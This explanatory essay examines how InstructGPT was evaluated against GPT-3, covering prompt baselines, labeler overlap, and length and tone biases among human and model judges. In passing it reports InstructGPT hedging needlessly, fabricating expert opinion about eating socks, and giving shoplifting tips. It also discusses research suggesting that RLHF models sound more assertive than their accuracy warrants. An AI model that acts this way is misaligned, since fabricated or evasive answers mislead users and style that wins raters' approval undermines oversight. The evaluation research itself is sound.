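A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Suppose three next tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At a temperature of 0.7, these become about 69%, 26% and 5%, so the least likely token appears about half as often. At 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

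For the sample outputs in the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI used a temperature of 0.7 for GPT-3 and 1 for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues explain that GPT-3 does poorly at high temperatures and note that the difference slightly disadvantages InstructGPT. So if labelers judged outputs made with these settings, the temperatures favored GPT-3.

Later work confirms that base models are sensitive to such settings. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested the base version of Mistral-7B under different settings on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. With greedy decoding and a penalty on repeated tokens, the model scored 6.61 on first turns without worked examples, compared with 7.00 with a carefully written prompt. The tuned version's score stayed about the same across settings.

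With the prompt in place, the base model scored similarly under nearly all sampling settings. The exception was a temperature of 1 with no limit on unlikely tokens, which OpenAI avoided for GPT-3's samples. The sampling settings therefore probably did little to hurt prompted GPT-3. A repetition penalty might still have helped, since a base model that starts repeating itself tends to continue.

### Longer prompts and better examples

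The most natural way to improve on Almeida's prefix would be to make it longer. Askell and colleagues used a prompt of about 4,600 words, made up of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Two of them wrote it without testing or refining it. In their experiments, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, asked for help with anything they liked and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies.

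These workers only slightly preferred models with the full prompt to models with a single example conversation. The result suggests that most of the benefit comes from the first example or so, and that the length of OpenAI's prefix wasn't a serious handicap. The comparison didn't include a model trained with RLHF, so it can't show how close a long prompt would have come to InstructGPT. The full prompt wouldn't have fitted into GPT-3 anyway, because OpenAI's models could handle only about 2,000 tokens at a time, including the request and the answer.

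Lin and colleagues found that the style of the examples mattered more than their number. Their method, URIAL (Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment), puts a short description of a helpful, honest assistant and three worked examples before every request, 1,011 tokens in all. The answers in the examples open warmly, go through numbered points in detail, and close with a friendly summary. In one example, the assistant politely declines to help torture a friend.

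One study compared four ways of prompting Llama 2 7B, a base model from Meta, on 800 ordinary requests. GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5.

| Prompt given to the base model | Helpfulness |
|---|---|
| A bare template marking the question and the answer | 3.05 |
| Fixed examples with plain answers | 3.32 |
| Examples chosen for each request from a collection of 800,000 | 3.98 |
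| URIAL's three fixed examples | 4.22 |

Meta's tuned version of the model, trained with RLHF, scored 4.10. The table bears on the complaint that OpenAI used one prefix for every task. Choosing examples to suit each request helped a good deal, but using the same three well-styled examples for every request helped more. A fixed prefix can therefore work very well if its examples are written in the right style. The plain examples barely improved on the template, so an hour's work could also have produced a prefix that missed most of the possible gain.

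A prefix can also lower a model's score. Zhao and colleagues replaced the answers in URIAL's examples with answers to different kinds of questions. With these mismatched examples, Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model, had a first-turn score of 3.73, compared with 6.25 with no examples and 6.95 with the original ones. When they removed the questions and left only the original answers, it scored 6.83, almost as high as with the complete examples. The model evidently learned from the examples what an answer should look like, and it learned the wrong thing from the mismatched ones. OpenAI's contest at least guarded against choosing such a prefix.

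### Why so few examples can do so much

Lin and colleagues also measured how much tuning changes a model's choice of words. At each token in a tuned model's answer, they checked how the base model ranked that token given the text up to that point. On average, it was the base model's top-ranked token 78% of the time and among the top three 92% of the time. The differences were mostly in openings, transitions and safety warnings, and they shrank as the answer went on.

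This fits OpenAI's suggestion that tuning mainly "unlocks" abilities the base model already has. If a prefix starts the answer the right way, the base model may be able to write much of the rest without tuning.

However, the percentages make the two models look more alike than they are, because at every step the base model was continuing the tuned model's text rather than its own. When a base model writes the whole answer, a bad second sentence becomes part of the text it continues from, so a small difference at each token can lead to a very different answer.

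### Prompted base models against tuned ones

In the original tests, URIAL did better than tuning on strong base models. Across all the qualities that Lin and colleagues measured, including safety, Mistral-7B scored 4.63 out of 5 with URIAL, while Mistral's own tuned version scored 4.44. The judges were again language models (GPT-4 for ordinary requests and ChatGPT for unsafe ones), which have their own biases.

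Human annotators also compared pairs of answers to 100 requests. With Mistral-7B, they preferred URIAL in 20.0% of comparisons and the tuned model in 8.9%, and the other 71.1% were ties. URIAL's win rate is therefore 69% without the ties, or 56% if each tie counts as half a win. Only about 30 comparisons had a winner, so URIAL's lead could be due to chance. The ties are better evidence, and they suggest that annotators usually found the two answers about equally good. Labelers who compared prompted GPT-3 with InstructGPT, by contrast, usually preferred InstructGPT.

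Ponce and Etchegoyhen got less favorable results when they tested URIAL on newer models in English, French, Spanish and Basque, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows scores out of 5, averaged over helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement. The two Llama 2 rows use results from Lin and colleagues, and the other rows come from Ponce and Etchegoyhen. The last column shows the share of the gap between the bare template and the tuned model that URIAL closed.

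| Base model | Bare template | URIAL | Tuned version | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (English) | 3.16 | 4.34 | 4.36 | 99% |
| Llama 2 70B (English) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 4.60 | 111% |
| EuroLLM 9B (English) | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (English) | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 | 34% |
| Latxa 8B (Basque) | 2.98 | 3.99 | 4.57 | 64% |

OpenAI's prefix removed about half of InstructGPT's lead, measured in log-odds, which is less than URIAL achieved for any model in the table except Llama 3.1 8B. The units differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests a better prefix might have helped GPT-3 more.

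Ponce and Etchegoyhen suspect that the gap is wider for the newer Llama because Meta trained it on human preferences, while EuroLLM's makers didn't train their model that way. That can't be the whole explanation, because URIAL matched the tuned Llama 2 models, which Meta also trained on human preferences.

Scores from Zhao and colleagues suggest that prompting fell behind tuning because companies got better at tuning. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, the base model's first-turn score with the URIAL prompt rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the tuned model's rose from 7.37 to 8.96.

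The tuned version led on first turns in seven of the nine model pairs, and its average lead over all nine was 0.8 points. On second turns it led in every pair, by an average of 2.0. For GPT-4, whose base version OpenAI let the researchers use, the tuned model led by 1.0 on first turns and 4.0 on second turns.

The wide gap on second turns is partly due to the prompt. URIAL's examples each contain one question and one answer, so they don't show how to handle a follow-up. Zhao and colleagues added three two-turn conversations to the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, and its second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.71, closing more than half the gap to the tuned model's 7.73. The first-turn results are more relevant to the InstructGPT study, because only about 8% of customers' prompts were chat and labelers judged a single output for each prompt.

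They also searched for better examples, much as OpenAI did with its contest, but on a larger scale. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the best, and repeated the process for a fifth and a sixth. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first-turn score rose from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. About three quarters of the gain came from the fourth example.

That result overstates the benefit of the search, because the researchers chose the examples using the same benchmark questions on which they reported the score, although they used a different version of GPT-4 as judge when choosing. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of 805 requests, adding all three examples raised the model's win rate against a fixed opponent only from 7.3% to 8.2%. For Mistral-7B, the rate rose from 8.2% to 8.6%. Adding many more random examples didn't help much either, since scores leveled off after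 10 to 30.

A further experiment compared prompting and fine-tuning on the same examples. With up to 50 examples, Mistral-7B did equally well on first turns whether the examples were in its prompt or used for fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B needed about 2,000 training examples before tuning matched its best prompt. Tuning then kept improving with more data, while prompting did not. OpenAI had roughly 13,000 prompts with example answers for supervised fine-tuning alone, far more than a prompt could hold or a base model could use. So a large part of InstructGPT's remaining lead could come from the amount of data, and no prefix would have removed that part.

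It is unclear how far this applies to GPT-3. Base models from 2023 and later probably saw chatbot conversations and answers in their training text, which would make them easier to prompt into acting as an assistant. GPT-3's training text dates from before such chatbots were common. On the other hand, InstructGPT was an early attempt at RLHF, and in the later tests prompting competed best with early or simple tuning.

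### Is an expertly prompted model the right baseline?

Most people don't write a thousand tokens of examples before asking a question, so for them the 85% win rate over plain GPT-3 is the fair figure.

OpenAI could have placed Almeida's prefix before every request automatically, so customers wouldn't have had to write it or even see it. Lin and colleagues point out that a provider can process a fixed prefix once and store the result, which keeps the extra computation low. The main drawback would have been the space the prefix took up. OpenAI allowed up to 1,000 tokens for a request and 1,000 for an answer, so a prefix as long as URIAL would have left no room for the longest requests. But the median request was 49 tokens, so most customers would hardly have noticed.

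Context distillation, a technique from Askell and colleagues, avoids using context space for the prompt. It trains a new model to behave without the prompt as the original model behaves with it. If C is the prompt and X is ordinary text, the training makes the new model's probabilities for X as close as possible to the original model's probabilities for X given C. Workers preferred the prompted model to the distilled one only about 53% of the time.

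A distilled model takes plain requests, just like InstructGPT, and its training uses no rankings or example answers from labelers beyond the conversations in the prompt. This makes it a good baseline for the claim that human feedback made GPT-3 more helpful. The closest match in the InstructGPT study is prompted GPT-3, so the 71% is the better figure for that claim, even though ordinary users would never have typed the prefix.

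The comparison with prompted GPT-3 also arguably favored GPT-3 too much, because an expert had worked on its prompt while InstructGPT received customers' requests unedited. Tuned models benefit from expert prompting too. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) built a system that shows a language model a few inputs and outputs from a task, has it propose instructions that could have produced them, and keeps the instruction that works best. On 24 short language tasks, InstructGPT averaged 0.749 with instructions written by people and 0.810 with the system's instructions, which removed about a quarter of the errors that remained with the human-written ones (both scores are averages over the middle half of the results).

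Those tasks have answers that a program can check, so the gain might not carry over to stories and advice. Still, the gain shows that how much prompting is fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. To compare the models at their best, researchers should search for good prompts for both. To find out what training adds for people who type plain requests, they should give the base model a good hidden prefix and the tuned model none, which is close to what OpenAI did.

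The weakness of OpenAI's prompted GPT-3 baseline is its short prompt search. If prompted GPT-3 still failed to give a usable answer on 10% to 20% of prompts, a better prefix and cleaner stopping would have reduced InstructGPT's lead by another 0.15 to 0.3 in log-odds, lowering its win rate from 71% to between 64% and 68%. The failure rate is a guess based on how other base models behave. Better-styled examples might have helped GPT-3 more than that, since URIAL's examples improved answers that were already usable. But for most later models, the tuned version still beat the base version with a good prompt, so probably no prefix short enough for GPT-3 would have closed the gap.

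## Did the labelers judge by the standards the model was trained on?

The roughly 40 contractors who compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 also supplied the example answers and rankings that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. The 85% win rate therefore partly measures how well InstructGPT learned to match their preferences, which had no influence on GPT-3.

This overlap isn't a problem when checking whether the training worked, since the people who set the standards are the right ones to judge whether the model meets them. But it confounds claims about users in general. Ouyang and colleagues make a narrower claim, writing that their procedure aligns GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mainly their labelers and researchers.

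### How OpenAI chose and guided the labelers

OpenAI hired the labelers through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs, wrote answers to sensitive requests, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt they could identify offensive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flags and the rankings, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers.

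The labelers' tastes were thus fairly close to the researchers' from the start, and the work probably brought them closer. OpenAI trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and revised the instructions as the project went on. According to OpenAI's announcement, researchers also gave labelers feedback on specific examples and talked with them informally. All of this makes the labelers' judgments more consistent, but also weaker evidence of what an outsider would prefer.

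The labelers' preferences also shaped the SFT baseline. After one pass through the example answers, further training made the SFT models worse at predicting answers they hadn't seen. OpenAI still trained them for 16 passes because the extra training raised both the reward model's scores and the labelers' ratings. OpenAI also used the reward model to choose the final version.

### The "customer assistant" standard

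In its guidelines for the final evaluation, OpenAI asked labelers to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. In borderline cases, labelers were to imagine getting help from a "customer assistant" and pick the output they would rather receive. One of the yes-or-no questions about each output also mentioned a customer assistant, so labelers probably had one in mind even when the choice was easy.

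This standard suits a model trained on contractors' answers to requests. GPT-3 was trained mostly on web pages, few of which are replies to someone asking for help. The next paragraph of a news story or another exam question can be good text but would be unsuitable as a customer assistant's reply.

The standard is reasonable when a customer has asked a direct question, but it fits less well when the customer wants something else. One of OpenAI's example prompts describes a chatbot named Marv that "reluctantly answers questions with sarcastic responses". A good continuation is rude, but a labeler thinking about customer service might prefer a politer one. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing, where a reader might want other things besides a helpful manner.

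At least one of the team's standards seems to have passed into the model as a fault. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed factors such as the cannonball's density. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", or openness about uncertainty. If the labelers still liked hedging during the evaluation, InstructGPT would have gained votes for a habit that many users find annoying. (GPT-3's answer was that pumpkins are strong magnets, so the hedge probably wins this one on any standard.)

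The standards for training and evaluation weren't identical, though. While collecting training data, OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluation, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks. They were to favor a more helpful output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

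The change should have hurt InstructGPT on harmful requests. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, InstructGPT offered several tips, while GPT-3 listed more questions, including how to get away with murder. But labelers marked only 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as sensitive. Putting truthfulness first probably helped InstructGPT on the 11.8% of test prompts whose answers should draw only on supplied text, because InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on such tasks. The net effect on InstructGPT's win rate was probably small and could have been positive or negative.

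### Labelers who had supplied no training data

Researchers had worried about this kind of overlap before InstructGPT. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied datasets written by paid workers. One of them, OpenBookQA, contains about 5,500 science questions, most of them written by a small share of its 84 writers. When Geva and colleagues trained a model on some writers' questions and tested it on other writers' questions, its accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random selection of questions. On MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples by 380 writers, the drop was at most 5 points. The researchers recommended using different people to write the training and test data.

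OpenAI also collected judgments from a separate group of "held-out" labelers, who had produced none of the training data and had taken no screening test. They preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original labelers did. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that InstructGPT won by learning the quirks of 40 people. It also suggests that the win didn't depend on picking labelers who agreed with the researchers.

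In a second experiment, OpenAI split its training labelers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four, and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. The reward models were right 69.6 ± 0.9% of the time for the group left out and 72.4 ± 0.4% for the groups they were trained on. Guessing would be right half the time, so their margin above chance was 19.6 points for the group left out, seven-eighths of the 22.4 points for the other groups.

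The missing eighth is a rough estimate of how much InstructGPT gained from the tastes of particular labelers. If its lead over GPT-3 also shrank by an eighth with new judges, it would fall by about 0.2 in log-odds, taking the win rate from 85% to 82%. Against prompted GPT-3, the lead would fall by about 0.1, taking the win rate from 71% to 69%. Ouyang and colleagues describe the held-out labelers' results only as similar and present them in a chart, so changes this small could easily go unnoticed.

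Neither experiment could detect a bias that all its labelers shared. The held-out labelers came from the same two companies, worked for the same researchers, and almost certainly followed the same guidelines. The five groups in the second experiment had all passed the screening test and could all use the same chat room. If the "customer assistant" standard favored InstructGPT, it would have done so with all of these labelers.

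Instructions can bias results even when the people change. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 language benchmarks and found that workers copied patterns from the examples in their instructions. Models trained and tested on the resulting data could then look better than they were. These workers were writing examples rather than judging outputs, but the lesson also applies to OpenAI's test, because new labelers who read the same instructions as the original group are not fully independent of it.

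The form of the judgments may also matter. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) trained one reward model on scores that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chatbot model, gave to single answers, and another on its choices between two answers. Each reward model was used to pick the best of several answers by Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, and people judged the chosen answers against a reference model's answers.

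| How people judged the answers | Gain over plain Alpaca, reward model trained on choices | Gain over plain Alpaca, reward model trained on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | 11.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Scoring single answers | 4 points | 5 points |

The human judges had not supplied any of the training feedback, but each method still did better when the judging matched the training. The difference in the second row is only one point, so the pattern rests mostly on the first row, and choices may simply be better training data. OpenAI both trained and evaluated InstructGPT with rankings, so the model may have had a small advantage of this kind with the held-out labelers too.

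### How often the labelers agreed

OpenAI also reported how often labelers agreed on which of two outputs was better. The table lists its figures with three from two other studies. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others, and counted half a point when only one of the two was a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices.

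| Judgments compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's training labelers with each other | 72.6 ± 1.5% |
| OpenAI's held-out labelers with each other | 77.3 ± 1.3% |
| OpenAI researchers with each other, on summaries in an earlier project | 73 ± 4% |
| One person with the majority of three others (Bansal and colleagues) | 62.7% |
| The same person three days later, strong preferences (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 73.9% |
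| The same person three days later, slight preferences (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | 58.6% |

OpenAI's labelers agreed well by these standards. They agreed with each other about as often as the people in the 2026 experiment agreed with their own earlier strong preferences, though that experiment used different answers and a very small sample of ten people.

Surprisingly, the unscreened labelers agreed more than the screened ones, perhaps because their comparisons were easier. Most of the training rankings covered outputs from similar SFT models, whereas an unscreened labeler comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 would often have had an obvious choice. Whatever the reason, the screening test was evidently not needed to get consistent judgments.

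An agreement rate can be turned into an estimate of how often one labeler goes along with the prevailing view. If each labeler picks the more popular output with probability q, two labelers agree with probability

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If two labelers agree on 72.6% of comparisons, a labeler makes the same choice as most of the team about 84% of the time. If they agree on 77.3%, the figure is about 87%. These are upper limits, because the average rate will be lower if some comparisons divide labelers more than others. So on average, at least one labeler in eight would have chosen differently from most of the team.

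The study can't show which comparisons those were, because Ouyang and colleagues say that, to save money, they had only one contractor label most comparisons. An 85% win rate could therefore mean that every labeler would prefer InstructGPT on 85 prompts out of 100, or that 85% of labelers would prefer it on every prompt. The first would suggest that InstructGPT handles some requests worse than GPT-3, and the second that a minority of people have different tastes.

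Relying on a small team also adds some uncertainty to the headline figure. Suppose that about 500 comparisons were split equally among 40 labelers, and that InstructGPT's win rate varied between labelers with a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin of error for a wider population of similar labelers would then be about 4 points instead of 3, which is still far too small to cast doubt on the result.

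### Judging other people's requests

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the labelers could guess wrong about what a user wanted, because the labelers hadn't written the customers' prompts. One example prompt is just the words "start with where".

Labelers also didn't know what a customer would do with an output. OpenAI at first asked them whether each output was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation. For example, an offensive sentence would be harmful in a public chatbot but useful to someone building a filter for offensive text.

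Some evidence from another field suggests that outsiders can badly misread a writer. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in their own posts with the emotions that other people and language models saw in those posts. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. A request for five career ideas is much easier to interpret than a mood, so labelers surely understood most prompts better than this.

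Misreadings could have moved the win rate in either direction. If labelers in effect chose at random on the 7.9% of test prompts whose intent they found unclear, customers would have preferred InstructGPT 88% of the time instead of 85%. If labelers instead preferred InstructGPT on the unclear prompts as often as on the others, but customers would have preferred GPT-3's output on every unclear prompt, the customers' win rate would have been 78%. The customers' true win rate is probably well inside this range, unless labelers also misread many prompts that seemed clear to them.

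Customers may have had different tastes from the labelers even when the request was clear. Of the nineteen labelers who answered an anonymous survey, about three-quarters were under 35, nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%). The customers came from a waitlist that had started with OpenAI employees.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on answers to their own prompts, so they don't have to guess what someone else wanted. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, used these votes to see how far individuals depart from the average. They took 115 users who had each voted at least 25 times, ranked 20 models separately for each user, and compared these rankings with the one for all users. A correlation of 1 would mean that a user's ranking matched the overall ranking exactly, and 0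 would mean that the two were unrelated. The average correlation was 0.04 when the rankings were computed with the Bradley-Terry model, and 0.43 with Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts two competitors' scores after each contest.

Gârbacea and colleagues have too few votes per user to fully support their conclusion that a single leaderboard fails most users. The users averaged 59 prompts each, or about six votes per model. A model that wins 60% of its contests overall has a 46% chance of winning three or fewer out of six, so even users with identical tastes would get quite different rankings. Bradley-Terry scores are especially unreliable with so few votes, because a model that wins or loses all its contests has no finite score.

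The 0.43 is a sign of real agreement, and random variation in the votes probably hides further agreement. The paper suggests that the higher Elo figure comes from smoothing toward the average ranking, but it calculates each user's Elo scores from that user's votes alone, and nothing in the method would pull those scores toward what other people prefer.

Some of the differences between users also appear to be real. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted individual Elo scores from what people asked about and how they wrote. For 18 users they had set aside, the predictions had 35% less error than using the average scores. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, because they had tuned the prediction method on the same 18 people.

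These users were mostly choosing between chatbots that had all tried to answer. People who disagree about which of two good answers is better may still agree that either beats a list of exam options. Differences in taste between labelers and customers therefore matter less for InstructGPT's win rate over plain GPT-3, which often gave no answer, than for its 71% win rate over prompted GPT-3, which answered more often.

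## Do judges reward length, format and tone apart from content?

Training on human feedback changed the length, layout, hedging and tone of GPT-3's answers, as well as their accuracy and relevance. A labeler who ranks one output above another judges all of these together, so an overall preference can't show which changes led to it.

Ouyang and colleagues published an example of InstructGPT's mistakes that shows how hard it is to separate tone from content. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT wrote nearly 160 words of smooth prose. It cited unnamed experts for the theory that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, added that there was no hard evidence, and concluded that each person must decide why eating socks matters to them. It wrote nothing about whether anyone should eat socks in the first place. Given the same question without a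 prefix, GPT-3 wrote about 60 words of mock-spiritual questions and answers that ended with the flavor of smelly feet. Both outputs are useless, but InstructGPT's sounds like a knowledgeable assistant.

InstructGPT's evasive answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin is about three times as long as GPT-3's. It lists the distance between the two objects at the moment of impact as one of several "unpredictable factors", although that distance is always zero. A hurried reader could easily mistake this for thoroughness. But the answer eventually mentions that the cannonball might obliterate the pumpkin, so a labeler who preferred it to GPT-3's claim about magnets could have been rewarding the content, the style or both.

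Researchers later tried to separate the effects of style and content by changing one feature of an answer at a time. Some used people as judges and others used language models, and the two kinds of judge have different weaknesses.

### Long answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, chose 40 questions that need no special expertise, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each. Six answers were about 100 words long: one correct, three with factual errors of varying number and seriousness, one with spelling mistakes and one with bad grammar. The other six had the same qualities but were about 50 words long. They checked the answers by hand and edited them where GPT-4 had failed to make the requested mistakes. One answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga.

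The judges were 377 workers on Mechanical Turk, 20 "experts" with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, GPT-4, and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model. Wu and Aji turned the judgments into Elo ratings. If one kind of answer is rated d points above another, its expected win rate, with ties counted as half-wins, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The table uses this formula to convert their ratings.

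| Expected win rate | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer over short correct answer | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| Long correct answer over long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Long answer with major errors over short correct answer | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |

Crowd workers chose a long answer with several major errors over a correct answer half its length slightly more than half the time. The experts and both models usually chose the correct answer in that comparison, but they also favored longer answers when both were correct.

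The experts' figures are much less certain because they judged only 200 pairs, or about 33 for each kind of answer. Ratings based on so few comparisons have a standard error of around 60 points. The experts' preference for long correct answers over long false ones is too large to be due to chance, but their preference for short correct answers over long false ones could be.

Crowd workers and experts also agreed on individual judgments barely more often than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa of 0.08). GPT-4 and Claude-1 agreed much more (0.51), but GPT-4 rated long answers with several minor factual errors above short correct ones. It sometimes chose a long answer with major errors even after identifying them.

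Some of the preference for length in this experiment was justified, because the instructions asked judges to consider the "level of detail", and 100 words about stress can hold more advice than 50.

Wu and Aji then asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The long and short correct answers contained no factual errors, so they should have tied on accuracy. But the ratings imply that crowd workers would judge the longer answer more accurate 63% of the time, and experts 69%. Crowd workers also rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones. So judges who try to reward only accuracy may still favor longer answers, because fuller answers seem more accurate.

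### What lowers a rating

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, worked in the other direction, starting from ordinary model outputs and asking which faults people punish. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers rated each output from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A different group marked whether it had any of ten faults, such as repetition, irrelevance or factual errors. Hosking and colleagues then fitted a model of the form

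overall rating = baseline − (weight of fault 1 × whether it is present) − (weight of fault 2 × whether it is present) − …

Lasso regression, which sets a fault's weight to zero if the fault adds little to the prediction, gave six faults a nonzero weight. Refusing a reasonable request had by far the most influence, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much less. The faults with zero weight, including harmful content, each appeared in fewer than 1% of outputs, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much people mind them.

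The large penalty for refusals is relevant to GPT-3 because, although the model rarely declined a request explicitly, a user who asks for a trend in a news story and gets more of the story also has no answer. The crowd workers' ratings suggest that such failures would lose votes regardless of length or tone. They also suggest that once a model does answer, raters may penalize factual errors less than they should.

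Part of the reason is that checking facts takes effort. Agreement among crowd workers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors. Hosking and colleagues also mixed in outputs that the same model had written for a different request. Workers marked these down for relevance, as expected, but they also marked them as less factual, even though answering the wrong request doesn't make a statement false. A bad first impression apparently affected the rest of their judgment.

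### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that made models write in either an assertive tone or a cautious, uncertain one. Crowd workers again looked for errors, and the three researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 outputs for each type of error. The workers missed many factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers.

The workers thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than the models' normal ones, but they contained fewer, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. This comparison excludes outright refusals, which rose from 3.5% to 24% of outputs when the models were instructed to be cautious.

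Across all outputs, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't show that a confident tone caused the higher ratings. Hosking and colleagues suggest that RLHF makes models more assertive than their quality warrants, but their evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one RLHF-trained model, Llama 2 13B. The model that appeared most modest, Command 52B, was made by Cohere, where two of the three researchers worked.

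In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants how likely a model's answer was to be correct, rather than which answer they preferred. Participants saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation. The models were right on 50% to 63% of the questions. In one experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the extra words made it no more likely to be right.

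People became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the researchers matched the model's expressions of doubt to its internal probability of being right. InstructGPT's hedge about the pumpkin doesn't help readers in this way, because there is little real doubt about what happens to the pumpkin.

These results make it hard to say whether tone helped InstructGPT. Its hedging would probably have lost it votes with Hosking's crowd workers, but OpenAI had told its labelers to reward openness about uncertainty. The sock answer also mixes tones, hedging its conclusion while confidently reporting what nonexistent experts believe.

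### How often the longer answer wins

Planted errors and hidden instructions produce unusual texts, so ordinary comparisons are useful too. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, collected about 90,000 human judgments of 30 models in ten Indian languages. Many were votes on which of two answers was better. Three people voted on each pair, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

Human judges and GPT-4 both leaned slightly toward the longer answer. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time, and people favored it slightly more than GPT-4 did. The preference weakened when the gap exceeded 100 words. Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish, since many of the models were weak in these languages.

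People rejected both answers much more often than GPT-4 did. When people judged that both answers contained made-up information, they still picked a winner 53% of the time, while GPT-4 picked one 87% of the time. The researchers also noticed from reading individual cases that people liked friendly, well-formatted answers that used everyday language and examples.

The most recent large comparison is in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen trained annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each pair and checked facts when necessary. Twelve language models judged the same pairs.

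People chose the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons, and the models chose it in 64.9%. Ten of the twelve models chose longer answers more often than people did. The models also declared far fewer ties. Some of these differences could reflect human error, because only one person labeled each pair before a second reviewed the label.

When judging overall quality, models chose the longer answer about as often as people did if the lengths differed by less than 25%, but 9.1 percentage points more often than people did if one answer was at least twice as long as the other. Mikhailov and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wordiness, because longer answers also differ in content.

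Using more model judges wouldn't solve the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The five best agreed with each other more (a kappa of 0.46) than with people (0.28), and a majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best one alone. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) also tested model judges and found that the longer of two summaries won about 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although winners and losers differed by an average of only 13 or 14 words.

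Human preferences for length and tone look weaker in most data of this kind. In a collection of human choices, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that preferred answers were only slightly longer and slightly more positive in tone than rejected ones. Length, sentiment and politeness had little influence individually.

### Extra information or extra words

A preference for longer answers is a problem only when judges reward additional words that don't help the reader.

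Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effects of length and content with GPT-4 as the judge. They assumed that an answer's quality is the sum of its desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and its "information mass". They measured information mass by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the request.

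One experiment kept the information in the answers about the same and changed other qualities. Pasting three copies of an answer together tripled its length without adding information, and GPT-4 preferred the single copy. It also rejected answers filled with broad, unrelated details. A second experiment varied the amount of detail requested. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones.

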